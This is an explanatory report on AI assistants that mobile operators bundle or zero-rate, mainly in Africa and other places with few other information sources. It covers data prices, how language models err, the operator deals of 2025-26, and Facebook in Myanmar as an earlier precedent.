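# AI assistants bundled with mobile plans in places with few other sources of information

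## What a bundled assistant is and what makes an information environment thin

A bundled assistant is an AI chatbot that comes with a mobile phone plan. These assistants are general chatbots, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta AI, that use a large language model to write replies to what a person types or says. An operator, a company that runs a mobile network and sells service on it, can include an assistant in a plan by paying for the customer's subscription, by not charging for the data the assistant uses, or both. Operators and AI companies made a series of these deals in 2025 and 2026, some of them in African countries where most people are still offline.

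Zero-rating, the practice of leaving a chosen app or site out of a customer's data count, is older than AI chatbots. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, that operators in some countries sell data plans just for social media, or include a basic text version of Facebook and WhatsApp at no charge. The operator's network measures each customer's traffic, and its billing system skips traffic to or from an agreed list of addresses. The assistant is therefore free only while customers stay inside it. If they open a newspaper link in one of its replies, that normally counts toward their data use. This difference in price is why zero-rating repeatedly conflicts with net neutrality, the principle that network companies should treat all internet traffic alike, in price as well as speed.

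### What makes an environment thin

A thin information environment is a place where people have few independent sources to check a claim against. No single number measures thinness, but some of its parts are measurable: how many people are online, what data costs relative to income, how much web content is produced in the country, and how many news outlets report in the local language.

Sub-Saharan Africa is the usual example. Björkegren and colleagues start from figures showing that mobile broadband covers 85% of the region's population and 37% use the internet. Coverage had since risen to 90% by the end of 2024, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a yearly report from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026) gives 92% for the whole continent.

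The share of people online in Africa appears to have hardly changed. ITU (2025), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated it at 36% in 2025. (ITU counts most of North Africa with the Arab States, so its "Africa" is close to sub-Saharan Africa.) The earlier estimate was 37%, but the difference is probably not a real fall, because ITU revises its older estimates whenever better data come in. GSMA's figure for sub-Saharan Africa is lower, at 25% at the end of 2024, because it excludes people who go online only on a shared or borrowed phone. By GSMA's measure, almost 30% of people in Western Africa use mobile internet, compared with 16% in Central Africa.

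The "usage gap" is GSMA's term for people who live within coverage but do not use mobile internet. Building more masts will not do much for them. In sub-Saharan Africa they are 65% of the population, and at the recent pace the gap would take more than thirty years to close.

Price is one reason. In the least developed countries, a United Nations category of the poorest economies, the standard mobile data package that ITU (2026) tracks costs a median of 6.1% of national income per head, against an international target of 2%. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025), summarizing ITU's report from the year before, reported that five gigabytes a month cost more than a tenth of average monthly income in nine out of ten low-income countries. In Sierra Leone, a gigabyte cost about $1.01 by the estimate that Björkegren and colleagues use. Output per person there was $509 in 2021, or about $42 a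 month, so five gigabytes would take around 12% of it. Most people earn less than the average, so the share is higher for them.

People respond by rationing their data. According to ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription uses 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income countries. Björkegren and colleagues draw on a 2022 household survey of five African countries in which 77% of internet users said that something limited their use, and two thirds of those named the cost of data.

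When they do go online, most of what they find comes from other countries. Ballatore and colleagues (2017), whose audit Björkegren and colleagues cite, looked at search results for the names of capital cities. Fewer than 30% of the sampled results in sub-Saharan Africa had local content, compared with over 90% in North America. Björkegren and colleagues ran a sample of the Sierra Leonean teachers' queries through the local version of Google and collected the top five results for each. Only 2.2% of the sites had a Sierra Leonean web address, and 86% had American ones. An address is a rough guide, since a newspaper in Freetown can register a .com name, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

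News outlets in the local language are harder to count. A useful count would have to include radio and discount stations that read out the same ministry press release, because outlets that share a source can't serve as a check on each other. Language further limits the sources people can use. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026) reports that they are mostly absent from global AI systems, though some operators are now helping to build African language models. Many of these are low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text or recorded speech to train a model on. Hausa is one of them, despite having tens of millions of speakers.

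Most of these measures are about the internet, but a thin information environment can still have other sources. A person with no data may have several good radio stations and a well-read relative. Thinness also varies by subject, so a town with plenty of football coverage can have almost nothing in writing about land law.

### How an assistant reaches a phone

The assistant's own app is the fullest version, with photographs, voice and links, but it needs a smartphone and a data connection. Only some of the people counted in the figures above have both.

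A chatbot inside a messaging app is easier to use because the user already knows how to send a message. In the five-country survey, 76% of internet users went on social networks daily, while only 29% used web search daily. The Sierra Leonean teachers had a chatbot of this kind, which appeared as a contact in WhatsApp. When a teacher sent a message, the chatbot's software passed the conversation to an OpenAI model along with a system message, which contained standing instructions to act as an education assistant, use short and simple language, and assume a classroom with few resources. The model's reply arrived as an ordinary chat message.

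Text messages work on the cheapest handset and need no internet, but the replies have to be short. A voice call works on the same handset, and the caller doesn't need to be able to read. Software turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthetic voice speaks it. GSMA's *Unlocking AI for digital inclusion* identifies voice assistants as helpful for people with limited literacy. But converting speech to text and text back to speech can fail, especially in a language with few recordings to learn from. Even phone calls have limited reach, because only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind, by ITU's estimate.

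However a user sends a question, several companies handle it. The Sierra Leonean chatbot ran on OpenAI's model, inside Meta's messaging app, over a local operator's network, and a separate team had written its instructions. Any organization that offers users an assistant is a deployer, whether it makes the model, runs the network, or is a firm or charity working between the two. If an answer does harm, it may be unclear which of them should have caught it. They are expected to carry out human rights due diligence, which is a company's continuing effort to find, prevent and account for harm it may cause or contribute to.

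### How a language model answers, and why it can be wrong

A language model writes a reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. It uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, and repeats until the reply is finished. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting how the text in an enormous collection continues. Developers then train it further to prefer helpful replies and to refuse some requests. This later training and the filters on the assistant's input and output are the safeguards meant to prevent harmful answers.

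The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Models still get a great deal right, because true statements about a well-covered subject appear often in the training text, in many wordings, and so become the likely continuation. When the training text barely covers a subject, the likely continuation is something that only resembles a correct answer, such as a plausible name or a dose in the correct units. Models learn grammar and a confident tone from all of the training text, whatever its subject, so a wrong answer tends to read just like a right one.

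A shortage of text can cause two kinds of error. If there is little writing in a language, the model may misinterpret questions or give answers that are clumsily or incorrectly worded. If there is little writing about a place, the model can get local facts wrong even in perfect English, such as the planting dates in a district or the rules for school fees there. Researchers compare a model's performance across languages with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. These mostly measure the language problem, because a benchmark translated from English won't include questions about such local facts.

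Many assistants now search the web before they reply. This helps with recent events and lets the assistant show its sources, but a search can only find what somebody has published. Some subjects have so little reliable text that a few poor or planted pages can shape the answer. These subjects are called data voids, and they are more common in thin information environments.

### Why it matters which source comes first

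People discover that a statement is false when it conflicts with something they already know, when it conflicts with another source, or when they act on it. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 10 questions in every 100. A user with nothing else to go on can't tell those 10 answers from the other 90. If the user also has a second source that is wrong equally often, but independently, exactly one of the two will be wrong on about 18 questions. The answers will conflict, so the user knows to look further. Both will be wrong on only about one question. A user who compares the two will therefore see a conflict on about nine of the assistant's 10 mistakes, even though the second source is no more accurate than the assistant.

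The other source in that example helps only because it is independent of the assistant. A neighbour who asked the same assistant is no help, and a different assistant that learned from much the same web pages may be less help than it seems. The company is also worse off where users have nothing to compare the answers with, because people do not report errors they cannot detect.

Price also matters when a customer follows a link out of the free app. At Sierra Leone's data price, an average web page costs about a quarter of a US cent to load. Ten pages a day would cost about 72 cents a month, nearly 2% of average income, and a customer with a zero balance cannot open any.

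There are two opposed expectations about what assistants will do in such places. The hopeful one is that they let people skip the web, much as many Africans skipped landlines for mobile phones. The web that reached these users was foreign, heavy on data and laid out for large screens. A text reply uses a tiny fraction of the data, and the user can ask for simpler words. The information was often already online. Björkegren and colleagues found that for 74% of the teachers' questions, one of the top five search results held most of the core ideas in the chatbot's answer. The teachers lacked a cheap and readable way to get it. There are also signs of demand. Liu and Wang (2024), cited in the same study, found that lower-middle-income and low-income countries account for about 15% of the world's search traffic and about 25% of its chatbot traffic.

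The fear is that one unchecked source will replace many. A page of search results names several publishers, so even a person who opens only one result can see that others exist, whereas an assistant gives a single answer in one voice. If its maker, usually in another country, changes the model, the answer changes for everyone at once, and there is no local editor to complain to. The GSMA, which supports using AI to get people online, warns that systems trained on unrepresentative data can overlook the needs of marginalised groups.

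Much of this disagreement depends on what the assistant replaces. An answer that is right nine times in ten is a large gain for a teacher who would otherwise rely on an old textbook or a guess. But the assistant may be a loss if it draws people away from a local radio station whose staff know the district, even if its answers are more accurate on average. The kind of question also matters. The hopeful evidence comes largely from schoolwork, where a wrong answer about photosynthesis is easy to correct and nobody has a motive to plant one, and from a group of teachers of whom 95% named English as a main language at home. The fears are mostly about politics, conflict and health, often in other languages.

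A bundled assistant may not be anybody's first source of information. Zero-rating removes the cost of data, but GSMA (2026) found in its surveys that the biggest barrier is the price of the handset. At the end of 2025 an entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income, and rising memory prices have since made the cheapest smartphones much more expensive. So a free assistant app will mostly reach people who already own a smartphone, many of whom use WhatsApp or Facebook every day. They will come to the assistant after social media, though often before they have a habit of searching the web. People who have no other source are more likely to own a basic phone, or none, and only a text or voice service could reach them.

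## Data-free Gemini in Africa and the other operator deals of 2025 and 2026

Google announced its main operator deal for Africa on 11 November 2025. Its partner, Cassava Technologies, runs data centres and telecoms infrastructure and sells services to mobile operators. Woodward (2025), in *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa*, wrote that the cost of AI tools and the fear of running out of data hold back the use of AI on the continent. To address the fear of running out, the deal will let "eligible users" use the Gemini app without spending mobile data. To address the cost, they can also get six free months of Google AI Plus, a paid plan with higher limits than the free version of Gemini.

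Cassava will arrange the free data with partner companies, so customers will get it only if their own operator takes part. Neither Woodward nor Cassava named an operator, a country or a start date. They also did not define "eligible" or say who will pay for the traffic. They did not say how long the free data will last, so it might end with the subscription or continue after it.

Google has published eligibility rules for other offers. To get a free year of a student plan, people had to be 18 or older, live in a listed country (the list included Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) and sign up by 9 December 2025 (Google, 2025). In the Cassava deal, "eligible" could depend on age, country, handset or type of contract. The type of contract may matter most, because the large majority of African customers are prepaid, meaning they buy credit in small amounts and have no monthly bill. An offer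 for contract customers would miss nearly all of them.

Availability could also depend on the country. When Google expanded AI Plus in September 2025, its list included 20 African countries. It omitted Ethiopia, Chad, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but also South Africa, which is much richer, so income alone does not explain the omissions.

Both companies promised free data for the Gemini app, but AI Plus also includes a video-making tool, 200 gigabytes of cloud storage, and NotebookLM, which turns documents into study guides and audio summaries. Customers may have to use their own data for these, and video and storage use a lot of it. In Zimbabwe, the operator Econet sells data at about $1 a gigabyte with bonuses included, according to Daily News' *Econet launches XtraData Bundles, doubling data value for its customers* (2026). At that price, filling the storage would cost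 around $200.

The deal's free data is more distinctive than its subscription. In August 2026 Google began giving the subscription directly to students. Under the offer announced in *One year of Gemini, on us for students* (Okosi, 2026), eligible college and university students across Africa can have AI Plus free for 12 months, twice as long as the Cassava trial, whichever operator they use. But only an operator can decide not to charge for traffic on its own network.

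### What has started in Zimbabwe

Econet Wireless Zimbabwe appears to be the only operator that has publicly announced a free Gemini offer since the Cassava deal. When it launched a business unit called Econet AI in April 2026, it promised customers six months of free access to Gemini starting in May, according to Business Times' *Econet launches dedicated AI unit to drive digital transformation*. The offer is the same length as Google's trial, and the businessman Strive Masiyiwa founded both Econet and Cassava. A Cassava cloud service for Zimbabwean companies was introduced at the same event. But Business Times didn't mention an eligibility rule or free data, so Econet's customers may have received only the subscription.

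It is also unclear how many people took up the offer. For anyone who started in May, the six months ended in November 2026. Customers have to activate a subscription that comes through an operator. According to Google's help page, they receive a link with a unique code by text message, by email, in the operator's app or from a customer service agent, and then open it with a personal Google Account. Most owners of Android phones already have an account, but people who go online on a borrowed phone may not.

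Maya (2026), in *Econet steps up drive to make AI accessible to Zimbabweans*, reported in October that Econet AI had begun a nationwide campaign to reach a wider public through schools, small businesses and community gatherings. The campaign draws on methods that Econet used to popularise EcoCash, its mobile money service. That precedent is encouraging for Econet, because EcoCash gave many Zimbabweans a way to send and store money before they had a bank account. If an assistant does become some people's first source of written information, it could plausibly happen the same way, with a familiar company demonstrating the service in person.

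### What operators give away elsewhere

Deals outside Africa have clearer terms. The table has one row for each offer, and Vodafone has two because its free data and its free subscription follow different rules.

| Operator and country | What the customer gets | Price and length | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava's partner operators, Africa | Data for the Gemini app; Google AI Plus | Free; six months for AI Plus, no length given for the data | No start date given |
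| Econet, Zimbabwe | Gemini | Free for six months | November 2026 |
| Vodafone, Türkiye | Data for ChatGPT | Free for 12 months | June 2027 |
| Vodafone, Türkiye | ChatGPT Go, for contract customers | Free for three months, normally 750 lira | September 2026 |
| Jio, India | Google AI Pro | Free for 18 months, normally 35,100 rupees | April 2027 |
| Airtel, India | Perplexity Pro | Free for 12 months, normally 17,000 rupees | July 2026 |
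| Grameenphone, Bangladesh | Eight AI models | From 71 taka a month for students | No free period |
| Robi, Bangladesh | Several AI models | A subscription, or tokens bought with data bundles | No free period |

Vodafone Türkiye's offer is the best documented case of free data. It began on 10 June 2026, and Özenen (2026), in *Vodafone’dan ChatGPT işbirliği*, described it as a first for both the country and the Vodafone group. According to *Vodafone and OpenAI Announce Landmark ChatGPT Partnership for Users*, all customers, prepaid or on contract, can use ChatGPT for 12 months without drawing on their data allowance. Contract customers can also get three free months of ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheaper paid plan, normally about $16 for that period. Beeline in Kyrgyzstan zero-rates three competing assistants, Gemini, ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek.

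India's two largest operators have given away subscriptions. Jio includes Google AI Pro, a more expensive plan than AI Plus, and Airtel included a year of Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web to answer questions and lists its sources. Most Indians could not afford either plan at full price. Customers still use their own data for them, but this is a smaller obstacle in India than in most of Africa because Indian data is very cheap. Telkomsel in Indonesia combines the two approaches by selling ChatGPT Go together with mobile data.

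*Robi Axiata and Grameenphone join Bangladesh's AI subscription race* (Tanner, September 2026) reports that the two Bangladeshi operators launched rival AI services within days of each other. Grameenphone's OneAI offers eight models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, through the operator's app. Customers pay from their phone credit, and student plans start at about $0.57 a month. Robi's service offers a similar choice, and its customers can buy AI tokens, which are prepaid units of use, with their data bundles. Robi's chief executive, Ziad Shatara, told reporters that many Bangladeshis can't use foreign AI services because the companies require a credit card. A paid service can still reach these people if it accepts phone credit.

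The announcements are vague about what happens when a free period ends. Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity all have free versions, so a customer who loses a subscription can keep asking questions within lower limits. Losing free data is a bigger change for someone with no money, because every question then needs a data balance. A free trial can also turn into a charge. Outlook Business' *Airtel, Google Team Up to Offer Cloud Storage Subscription* reported that, under an older offer, contract and home internet customers would get six months of Google storage free, after which Airtel would add 125 rupees a month to their bills unless they cancelled. Prepaid customers are safer from a surprise charge because they receive no bill, though an operator could take the money from their credit if they had agreed to it.

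### How much difference free data makes

Typing to an assistant uses very little data. If each question and its answer take up 50 kilobytes, a generous allowance for text, twenty questions a day would use about 30 megabytes a month. Daily News reports that $5 buys 2.5 gigabytes from Econet, plus a bonus of the same size. At that rate, 30 megabytes is worth about six US cents, or three if the bonus is counted. Photographs, spoken conversations and generated video use far more, so free data saves more for people with good phones who use these features than for a farmer who types a question about maize.

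However, people may be put off by the upfront price of a bundle and uncertainty about data use, rather than by the price per message. The cheapest of those Econet bundles costs $5, and a customer whose data has run out cannot send even one message. Customers also can't easily see how much data an app is using, so those who ration data have reason to avoid an unfamiliar one. With zero-rating, they don't have to pay for the data or worry about how much the app uses.

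Vodafone's results suggest that this has an effect. More than a million customers activated the free ChatGPT package in its first month, as Telecompaper's *Vodafone Turkiye tops 1 million ChatGPT package users in one month* also reported. According to the company's press release, which appeared in Haber Şefi's *Vodafone Türkiye’nin ChatGPT kampanyaları rekora koşuyor*, mobile data use on ChatGPT rose by 36% per user per day, and these customers' total ChatGPT traffic rose to seven times its earlier level.

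If each user's traffic grew by 36% and the total grew sevenfold, the number of people using ChatGPT over the mobile network must have grown about fivefold (7 divided by 1.36 is 5.1), and only around a fifth of them would have used it over mobile data before. This assumes that Vodafone averaged over active users in both periods, which it did not specify. Some of the apparent newcomers had probably used ChatGPT over Wi-Fi before and stopped switching to Wi-Fi for it. Even so, most of the growth seems to have come from additional users rather than from existing users asking more.

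The free ChatGPT Go subscription was also popular. More than 700,000 contract customers claimed it. At a retail value of 750 lira each, their subscriptions came to about 525 million lira, already more than half of the 1 billion lira in customer benefits that Vodafone had forecast for the whole campaign. Retail value is a poor guide to what the deal cost Vodafone or OpenAI.

### What each company gets out of it

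Mobile operators sell much the same product, and a customer can often leave by changing a SIM card. A free assistant gives people a reason to stay. Vodafone distributes ChatGPT Go through its loyalty programme, where it was the most claimed reward in June. Only contract customers, who are usually worth more to an operator, can get the subscription. The same reasoning applies in rich countries such as Germany, where people have many other sources of information. TelcoTitans' *Telefónica taps OpenAI to give German customers an AI boost* describes a limited period of free ChatGPT Plus for existing O2 customers there.

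AI companies want to attract users early. TeckNexus' *AI in India* argues that the free premium plans offered there are meant to get people to try an assistant, form a habit and produce usage data in many languages and settings. India has more than 900 million internet users, so the income could be large even if only a small share of them later pay. Operators can collect the fees for the AI company by adding them to a phone bill or deducting them from phone credit. Advertising could also bring in money. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States in the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, which people on low incomes are most likely to use.

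Usage data is probably worth more to the AI company than to the operator. When a customer uses the ordinary Gemini or ChatGPT app, encryption hides the conversation from the network. The operator can see how much traffic goes to the assistant and when, while the AI company receives the questions themselves. With a service such as OneAI, customers reach the models through the operator's app, and whoever runs the software between the customer and the models may be able to read or store what people ask. That makes the operator more of a deployer than one that only does not charge for some traffic.

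Cassava becomes an intermediary between AI companies and African operators. In the same week as the Google deal, it launched an exchange that gives operators access to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic through a single connection, according to TechCabal's *Cassava’s AI exchange connects African telcos to OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*. An operator that joins would not have to negotiate with each AI company or build its own links to their systems. Cassava promises to manage the platform locally and to keep data in Africa. Free Gemini helps promote the exchange because Cassava can offer it to operators that are not yet customers. If the exchange succeeds, a handful of commercial agreements could determine which assistants are cheap to use in many countries.

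### Whether assistants really arrive first

Almost all of this evidence is about what companies have offered. There is much less evidence about who uses the assistants and what else those people read or listen to. Even news about African operators and AI is often about uses other than assistants. For example, Whitehead (2026), in *African Mobile Operators Move AI From Strategy to Deployment, GSMA Report Finds*, describes companies that use AI to predict equipment failures and run their networks more efficiently, which may give customers a better signal.

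Low-income countries have roughly 8% of the world's people but accounted for less than 1% of traffic to generative AI tools as of March 2024, according to the Liu and Wang estimate cited in the previous section. Nearly all of the 25% share reported there for poorer countries therefore came from lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India. The estimate predates all of the operator deals and measures website visits, so it misses the use of assistants inside WhatsApp.

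Microsoft estimated more recently that 16.3% of the world's people used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. The estimate uses anonymous data from devices that run Microsoft software, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The share was 24.7% in the "Global North" and 14.1% in the "Global South", a slightly wider gap than in the first half of the year. The southern group includes China, India and Brazil, so its average is a poor guide to use in Chad or Sierra Leone. The method is also weakest where people mostly use phones, because Microsoft has little software on them. Microsoft did estimate that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, and pointed to its free chatbot and to promotion by partner companies. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the finding fits the Turkish results, which also suggest that many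 people respond when an assistant is free and a company they know promotes it.

Assistants were still a minor source of news in 2025. For its annual *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed people in 48 countries and territories early that year and found that 7% used a chatbot for news each week, including 15% of those under 25. The surveys were online, and in Kenya and Nigeria they mostly reached younger, educated English speakers. They leave out people with few other sources of information, who would probably use chatbots less than the respondents because fewer of them are online. But a survey of internet users can't show what someone new to the internet would do with a free assistant.

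The Afrobarometer network interviews people face to face in more than 30 African countries, so it reaches people who are offline. It has long found that radio is the most common source of news. Someone who gets a free assistant in a Zimbabwean village may therefore have heard the news on the radio for decades. But the assistant could be the first source that answers their own questions in writing, and they may well have few other sources on subjects such as a sick goat or a rejected grant application.

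### Which of these markets are thin

Most of the operators with well-documented deals work in places where people have many other sources of information. Germany is a clear example. Türkiye also has fast networks and an enormous amount of online text in Turkish, though independent political news is scarcer than the size of the web suggests because the government blocks websites and prosecutes journalists. The best evidence on free data therefore comes from people who could already look things up elsewhere. It shows that removing the data charge brings in users, but not how people behave when they have nothing to compare the answers with.

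India, Indonesia and Bangladesh are harder to classify because conditions vary so much within each country. A student in Dhaka can read several newspapers in Bengali, and a Hindi speaker in Delhi has dozens of television channels, but speakers of a smaller language in a rural district may have little written about where they live. National figures and the operators' totals don't show these differences. Kyrgyzstan is in between. Many people there can read the large Russian-language web, but the Kyrgyz web is small, so how much a person can check depends heavily on which languages they read.

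The operators could learn much more from records they already hold. Their billing systems identify traffic to a zero-rated assistant, so they could count the customers who use the assistant in a given month and open almost nothing else, and those who had never used mobile data before the assistant became free. Finding out whether customers also get information from radio, relatives or Wi-Fi would still require a survey. But if very few customers fell into either group, that would be strong evidence against the idea that bundled assistants are reaching people before the rest of the web does.

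Among the countries with a named offer, Zimbabwe comes closest to having few other sources of information. It has several national newspapers, but they publish mainly in English, while most people speak Shona or Ndebele at home. Reading them online uses data and sometimes requires a subscription. For example, Maya's NewsDay article on Econet's campaign to bring AI to schools and community gatherings is open only to paying subscribers. A customer with the free assistant who can't afford a subscription could ask Gemini about the campaign but couldn't read the article.

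## Facebook in Myanmar: an earlier service that arrived first

Facebook in Myanmar is the closest precedent for a free assistant that reaches people before the rest of the web. In about five years, Myanmar went from having almost nobody online to having millions of people who got most of their news from Facebook. The company gained these users long before it had many staff who could read what they wrote. In 2017 the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country, while it and its supporters spread hatred of them on Facebook.

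People often retell this as a warning about free data. Free data was only part of it, and probably not the largest part.

### Cheap SIM cards and new phones

Before 2011, Myanmar's military government censored the press, and few people could afford the internet. The state-owned operator, Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT), had no competitors, and a SIM card cost hundreds of dollars in the early 2010s. MPT began releasing small batches of cheap cards in 2013. When Ooredoo of Qatar and Telenor of Norway started service in 2014, a card cost about $1.50.

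Mobile subscriptions rose from about 1 per 100 people in 2010 to 56 in 2014 and 96 in 2016, according to the 2018 findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission. One person can hold several SIM cards, so these figures overstate how many people had a phone. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2016* reported that just over 20% of people were online in 2015, up from less than 2% in 2013.

According to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR, most of the phones on sale came with Facebook already installed. Shopkeepers often set up accounts for customers who were new to the internet, and some kept the passwords and later used them for extortion. The assessment also found that many internet users didn't know how to use a browser or open an email account. Customers could therefore have a working Facebook account without knowing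 how to look anything up outside it.

The operators encouraged this with deals of their own. Telenor gave a free gigabyte of Facebook data to customers who topped up by a certain amount. Ooredoo offered free Facebook access, including photos and video, according to Internet in Myanmar, a trade site. Mytel, a fourth operator, partly owned by the army, gave six months of free Facebook data to people who registered their SIM cards through Facebook.

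### What Free Basics offered

Free Basics was a zero-rated Facebook product that gave people a simple version of Facebook and a menu of other basic sites without data charges. It grew out of Internet.org, an initiative that Facebook launched in 2013. At the launch in Colombia, which was then at war with the FARC rebels, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the internet and social media would bring reconciliation and peace. India's ban on discriminatory data pricing ended the service there in early 2016, but Facebook kept expanding it elsewhere and, by its own count, offered it in more than 65 countries by mid-2017.

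Free Basics launched in Myanmar in July 2016 through MPT. Facebook Flex launched with it and let MPT's customers read Facebook free of data charges if they went without pictures. Free Basics closed in Myanmar in September 2017.

*Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), the best-known test of the product, covered Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines, but not Myanmar. Contributors to Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, used the app in each country. They wrote in MediaShift (2017) that no version adequately served the languages of the local population. They also found that the choice of sites was unbalanced and that Facebook collected data about everything people did inside Free Basics, including on other companies' services. One service on the menu prompted the tester to pay data charges as soon as they tapped on it.

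Facebook objected that a small group of contributors in a few countries could not represent millions of users, according to Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017). The objection is reasonable for claims about how people felt about the app, but it matters less for the finding about languages, because a single tester can check whether a menu is available in Urdu.

O'Maley and Kak, in a 2018 study for the Center for International Media Assistance in Washington, warned that zero-rating news could harm media pluralism. Outlets in the free package cost nothing to read, which makes all other outlets relatively more expensive. Even the included outlets may offer only some of their content. In Gebhart's *Zero-rating in emerging mobile markets* (2016), a graduate student in Accra complained that Free Basics had limited BBC News content and suspected that other countries got a better version.

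Free Basics also brought fewer new people online than its purpose suggests. The Alliance for Affordable Internet surveyed 8,000 users and found that only 12% had never been on the internet before, according to Engadget's *Case study finds the drawbacks of Facebook's 'free' internet*. About a third used it alongside ordinary data plans and public Wi-Fi. But it did bring people to Facebook. Loper compared parts of sub-Saharan Africa that already had Free Basics with parts that did not yet have it, and found that it increased social media use.

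### Whether people thought Facebook was the internet

BSR and the UN mission both wrote that in Myanmar, Facebook "is the internet". BSR based this partly on a report that the country had about 20 million internet users and about 20 million Facebook users in January 2018. The previous year's report in the same series put both numbers at 14 million. Because the two numbers matched exactly in both years, the compilers may have estimated one from the other. In the earlier year, only 49% of the users opened Facebook every day.

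Evidence from other countries is mixed. In survey results that Quartz published in 2015, 65% of respondents in Nigeria and 61% in Indonesia agreed that Facebook is the internet, compared with 5% in the United States. But people may agree with that statement without confusing the two. Gebhart interviewed 25 people in Ghana the same year, and none of them confused Facebook with the internet. They saw "free Facebook on Airtel" as an ordinary promotion by a mobile operator. Gebhart chose 18 men and 7 women for variety, interviewed them mostly in English, and did not intend the sample to represent the country.

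Where people can check a claim matters more than what they call the internet. Myanmar's independent news outlets were on Facebook too, and some had very large audiences. The 7 Days News page had 20.8 million followers, slightly more than the estimated number of Facebook users in the country. BSR heard that many people had between two and six accounts. Readers therefore had several sources, but these appeared in the same feed as posts from the army and nationalist monks. The UN mission thought that the government's use of Facebook for official announcements made people more likely to trust what they read there.

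### The violence of 2017

Violence between Buddhists and Muslims broke out in 2012 in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, and in 2014 in the city of Mandalay. In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, the army began what it called "clearance operations" in Rakhine. Soldiers killed civilians, raped women and burned whole villages. More than 600,000 people fled to Bangladesh in about six weeks. The United Nations mission concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide.

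On 11 October the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that it was an exaggeration to call the number of refugees very large. A committee under the civilian leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, dismissed reports of sexual violence with a banner that read "fake rape". In early September, anonymous chain messages spread across the country on Facebook Messenger. One version told Buddhists that Muslims were preparing an attack on 11 September, and another told Muslims the same about Buddhists. Local groups linked the messages to at least three violent incidents.

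The mission also tried Facebook's reporting system. A post accused a human rights defender of cooperating with the mission and called the person a traitor. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for the person's death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook took it down several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, at least 16 copies were still circulating.

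### How many people could read the posts

Facebook had very few reviewers who spoke Burmese until 2018. It had one in 2014, according to CPBF, a British campaign group for press freedom. Reuters found that it had two in early 2015 and that, before then, most people reviewing Burmese posts spoke English. Later in 2015 about four were working in Manila and Dublin. The consultancy Accenture, which did much of this work for Facebook, had moved its operation to Kuala Lumpur by 2016. By June 2018 Accenture had about 60 reviewers for Myanmar. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, gave Facebook's own figure of 99 that November.

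| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Early 2015 | 2 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| 2017 | Unclear | 14 million in January | Unclear |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | About 20 million | 200,000 |

The missing figure for 2017 matters most. Even in 2018, Facebook would tell WIRED only that it had "dozens of reviewers", according to *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*, and did not say whether any of them could read the country's other widely used languages.

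Software couldn't make up for the shortage. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a Burmese text encoding that differs from the international standard, Unicode, and this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before a user reported it, though the share rose to 63% by the third quarter of 2018. So during the worst of the violence, Facebook mostly depended on users to report hateful posts. Local organisations did much of this work unpaid, and one person told BSR that it felt as if Facebook had outsourced the job to them.

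These groups had been raising concerns since 2012. More reviewers and better software have not solved the problem. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) found that over a third of 232 hateful Facebook posts were still up after a month of observation, followed by reports and appeals.

### What the investigators concluded about Facebook

In March 2018, before the investigation was finished, the chair of the UN mission, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", as TIME reported. The mission was more careful in its final reports, which described Facebook as "a useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate and its response as "slow and ineffective". The mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had made people more receptive to calls for violence. But it left open how far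 Facebook posts had increased the violence, and asked for independent research. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

BSR interviewed about 60 people, mostly to plan what Facebook should do next. It found that posts had been linked to violence offline but that the relationship was "not fully understood". It warned against overestimating Facebook's role, because that could take attention away from the government and the army. One interviewee told BSR that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." BSR also credited Facebook with a large increase in free expression. In response, Warofka wrote that Facebook agreed it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using it to incite violence.

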